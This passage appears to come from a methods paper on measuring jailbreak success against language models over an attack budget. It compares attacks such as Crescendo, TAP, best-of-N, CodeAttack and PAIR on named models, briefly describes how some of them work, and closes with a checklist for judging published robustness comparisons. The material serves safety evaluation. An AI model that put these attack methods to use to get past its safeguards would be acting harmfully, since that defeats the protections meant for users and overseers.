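Crescendo, which gradually steers a harmless conversation toward the harmful request, ranks fourth in the first column and first in the last. XTeaming and ActorBreaker lose the most under the smaller budget, probably because both rely on restarting with a new approach. Changing the judge has an even larger effect on Foot-in-the-Door, whose success rate falls by 69 points.

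Some of the new rankings are uncertain. Crescendo's lead over XTeaming in the last column is 7.5 points, with a margin of error of about 10 points if we treat the two sets of results as independent. Both attacks used the same requests, so comparing them request by request might give a narrower margin.

Crescendo's success rate also rises when the budget shrinks, which could not happen if the small-budget results were the first ten exchanges of the same runs. The rise is small enough to be chance, but the two settings also differ in their retry rules. If an attack doesn't adapt to its budget, evaluators can avoid this problem by running it once with the large budget, recording when it first succeeds, and using those times to calculate the success rate at smaller budgets.

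He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, report such curves for 11 attacks. Their clock counts every response that the target generates, including refusals, blocked responses and any used to warm up the attack. Against Llama 3.1 8B, they compared best-of-N with TAP, which uses a second model to grow and prune a tree of possible prompts:

| Measure, over 200 requests | TAP | Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|
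| Success within 5 calls | 60.5% | 43.5% |
| Success within 100 calls | 91.5% | 96.0% |
| Average calls used, out of 100 | 16.2 | 27.4 |

TAP is better for an attacker with few calls, and best-of-N may be better for one with many. TAP's early lead of 17 points is well beyond the margin of error of about 10, but best-of-N's late lead of 4.5 points is about the same size as its margin. False positives from the judge may also inflate that late lead. When two curves cross like this, a single hazard ratio averages an early advantage with a later disadvantage, and a log-rank test can miss both.

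An attack can also run out of prompts to try. CodeAttack, which hides the request in a programming task, has eight fixed templates. One template succeeded on 62% of requests at the first call, and all eight together succeeded on 95.5%. Once all eight have been tried, the attack ends even if budget remains. He and colleagues carry its final rate forward to larger budgets, which correctly treats running out of templates as a competing event.

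The choice of attack can reverse a comparison between models too. With 100 calls, best-of-N succeeded on 71.0% of requests against OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b and 54.5% against GPT-4o. TAP succeeded on 22.5% against gpt-oss-120b and 85.0% against GPT-4o. Neither model is more robust in general. An attacker who can choose between the two methods would succeed more often against each model than with either method alone.

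An attack can require calls to the attacker's own model as well as to the target. Within 20 calls to GPT-5, TAP succeeded on 50% of requests and an attack called ReNeLLM on 31%, but TAP made 45 calls per request to the attacker's model and ReNeLLM made 26. He et al. report the two kinds of call separately because an attacker may be able to make many of one kind but few of the other.

*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Menon and Cheng, 2026) instead combines success and effort in one score. Each success counts as 1 minus a penalty, which grows with the square of the number of extra calls and is capped at 0.2. The paper penalizes extra calls because every call gives a deployed system another chance to notice the attack and intervene. An evaluator can model the risk of intervention directly as a competing hazard.

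Suppose one attack succeeds at the first call on 40% of requests, and another succeeds at the 20th call on 60%. With a maximum of 20 extra calls, the penalty lowers the second attack's score to 49%, still ahead of the first. If we replace the penalty with a 5% chance that the provider blocks the attacker after each call, only 38% of attackers reach the 20th call, and the second attack's success rate falls to 23%, behind the first. The ranking now depends on an assumption about the provider that readers can examine, rather than on the size of a penalty.

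Such a score also needs accurate times. Menon and Cheng tested PAIR, an attack that rewrites its prompt after each response, on three models. PAIR's success rates were 17%, 31% and 60%, and its scores were 13.6%, 24.8% and 48%. Each score is exactly 80% of the success rate, so every success received the maximum penalty. They report that PAIR used all 20 of its steps in these experiments, so the scores don't show how soon it first succeeded.

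### Checking a published comparison

| What to check | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Failure and judge | The groups have different judges, or nobody measured the judge's false positives over the full budget |
| Clock | The paper doesn't say whether refusals, retries, parallel samples and warm-up calls count as attempts |
| Budget and restarts | Each attack keeps its original settings, or only some attacks can start again |
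| Endings | The paper gives the number of failures in each group but not how the other runs ended |
| Crashes | One group lost more runs than the other, or the software replaced them |
| Quantity | The paper claims that a model resists each attempt better, but reports only cumulative incidence or a Fine–Gray ratio |
| Changes over time | A single ratio or final success rate stands in for curves that may cross |
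| Mechanism | The paper explains why a safeguard works without an experiment that separates the possible causes |
| Uncertainty | The interval treats repeated runs on one task as independent, or ignores that both groups had the same tasks |
| Cost to ordinary users | Nobody tested how often the safeguard closes harmless conversations or the agent abandons tasks it could finish |
| Scope | The paper ranks models in general after testing them with one attack |
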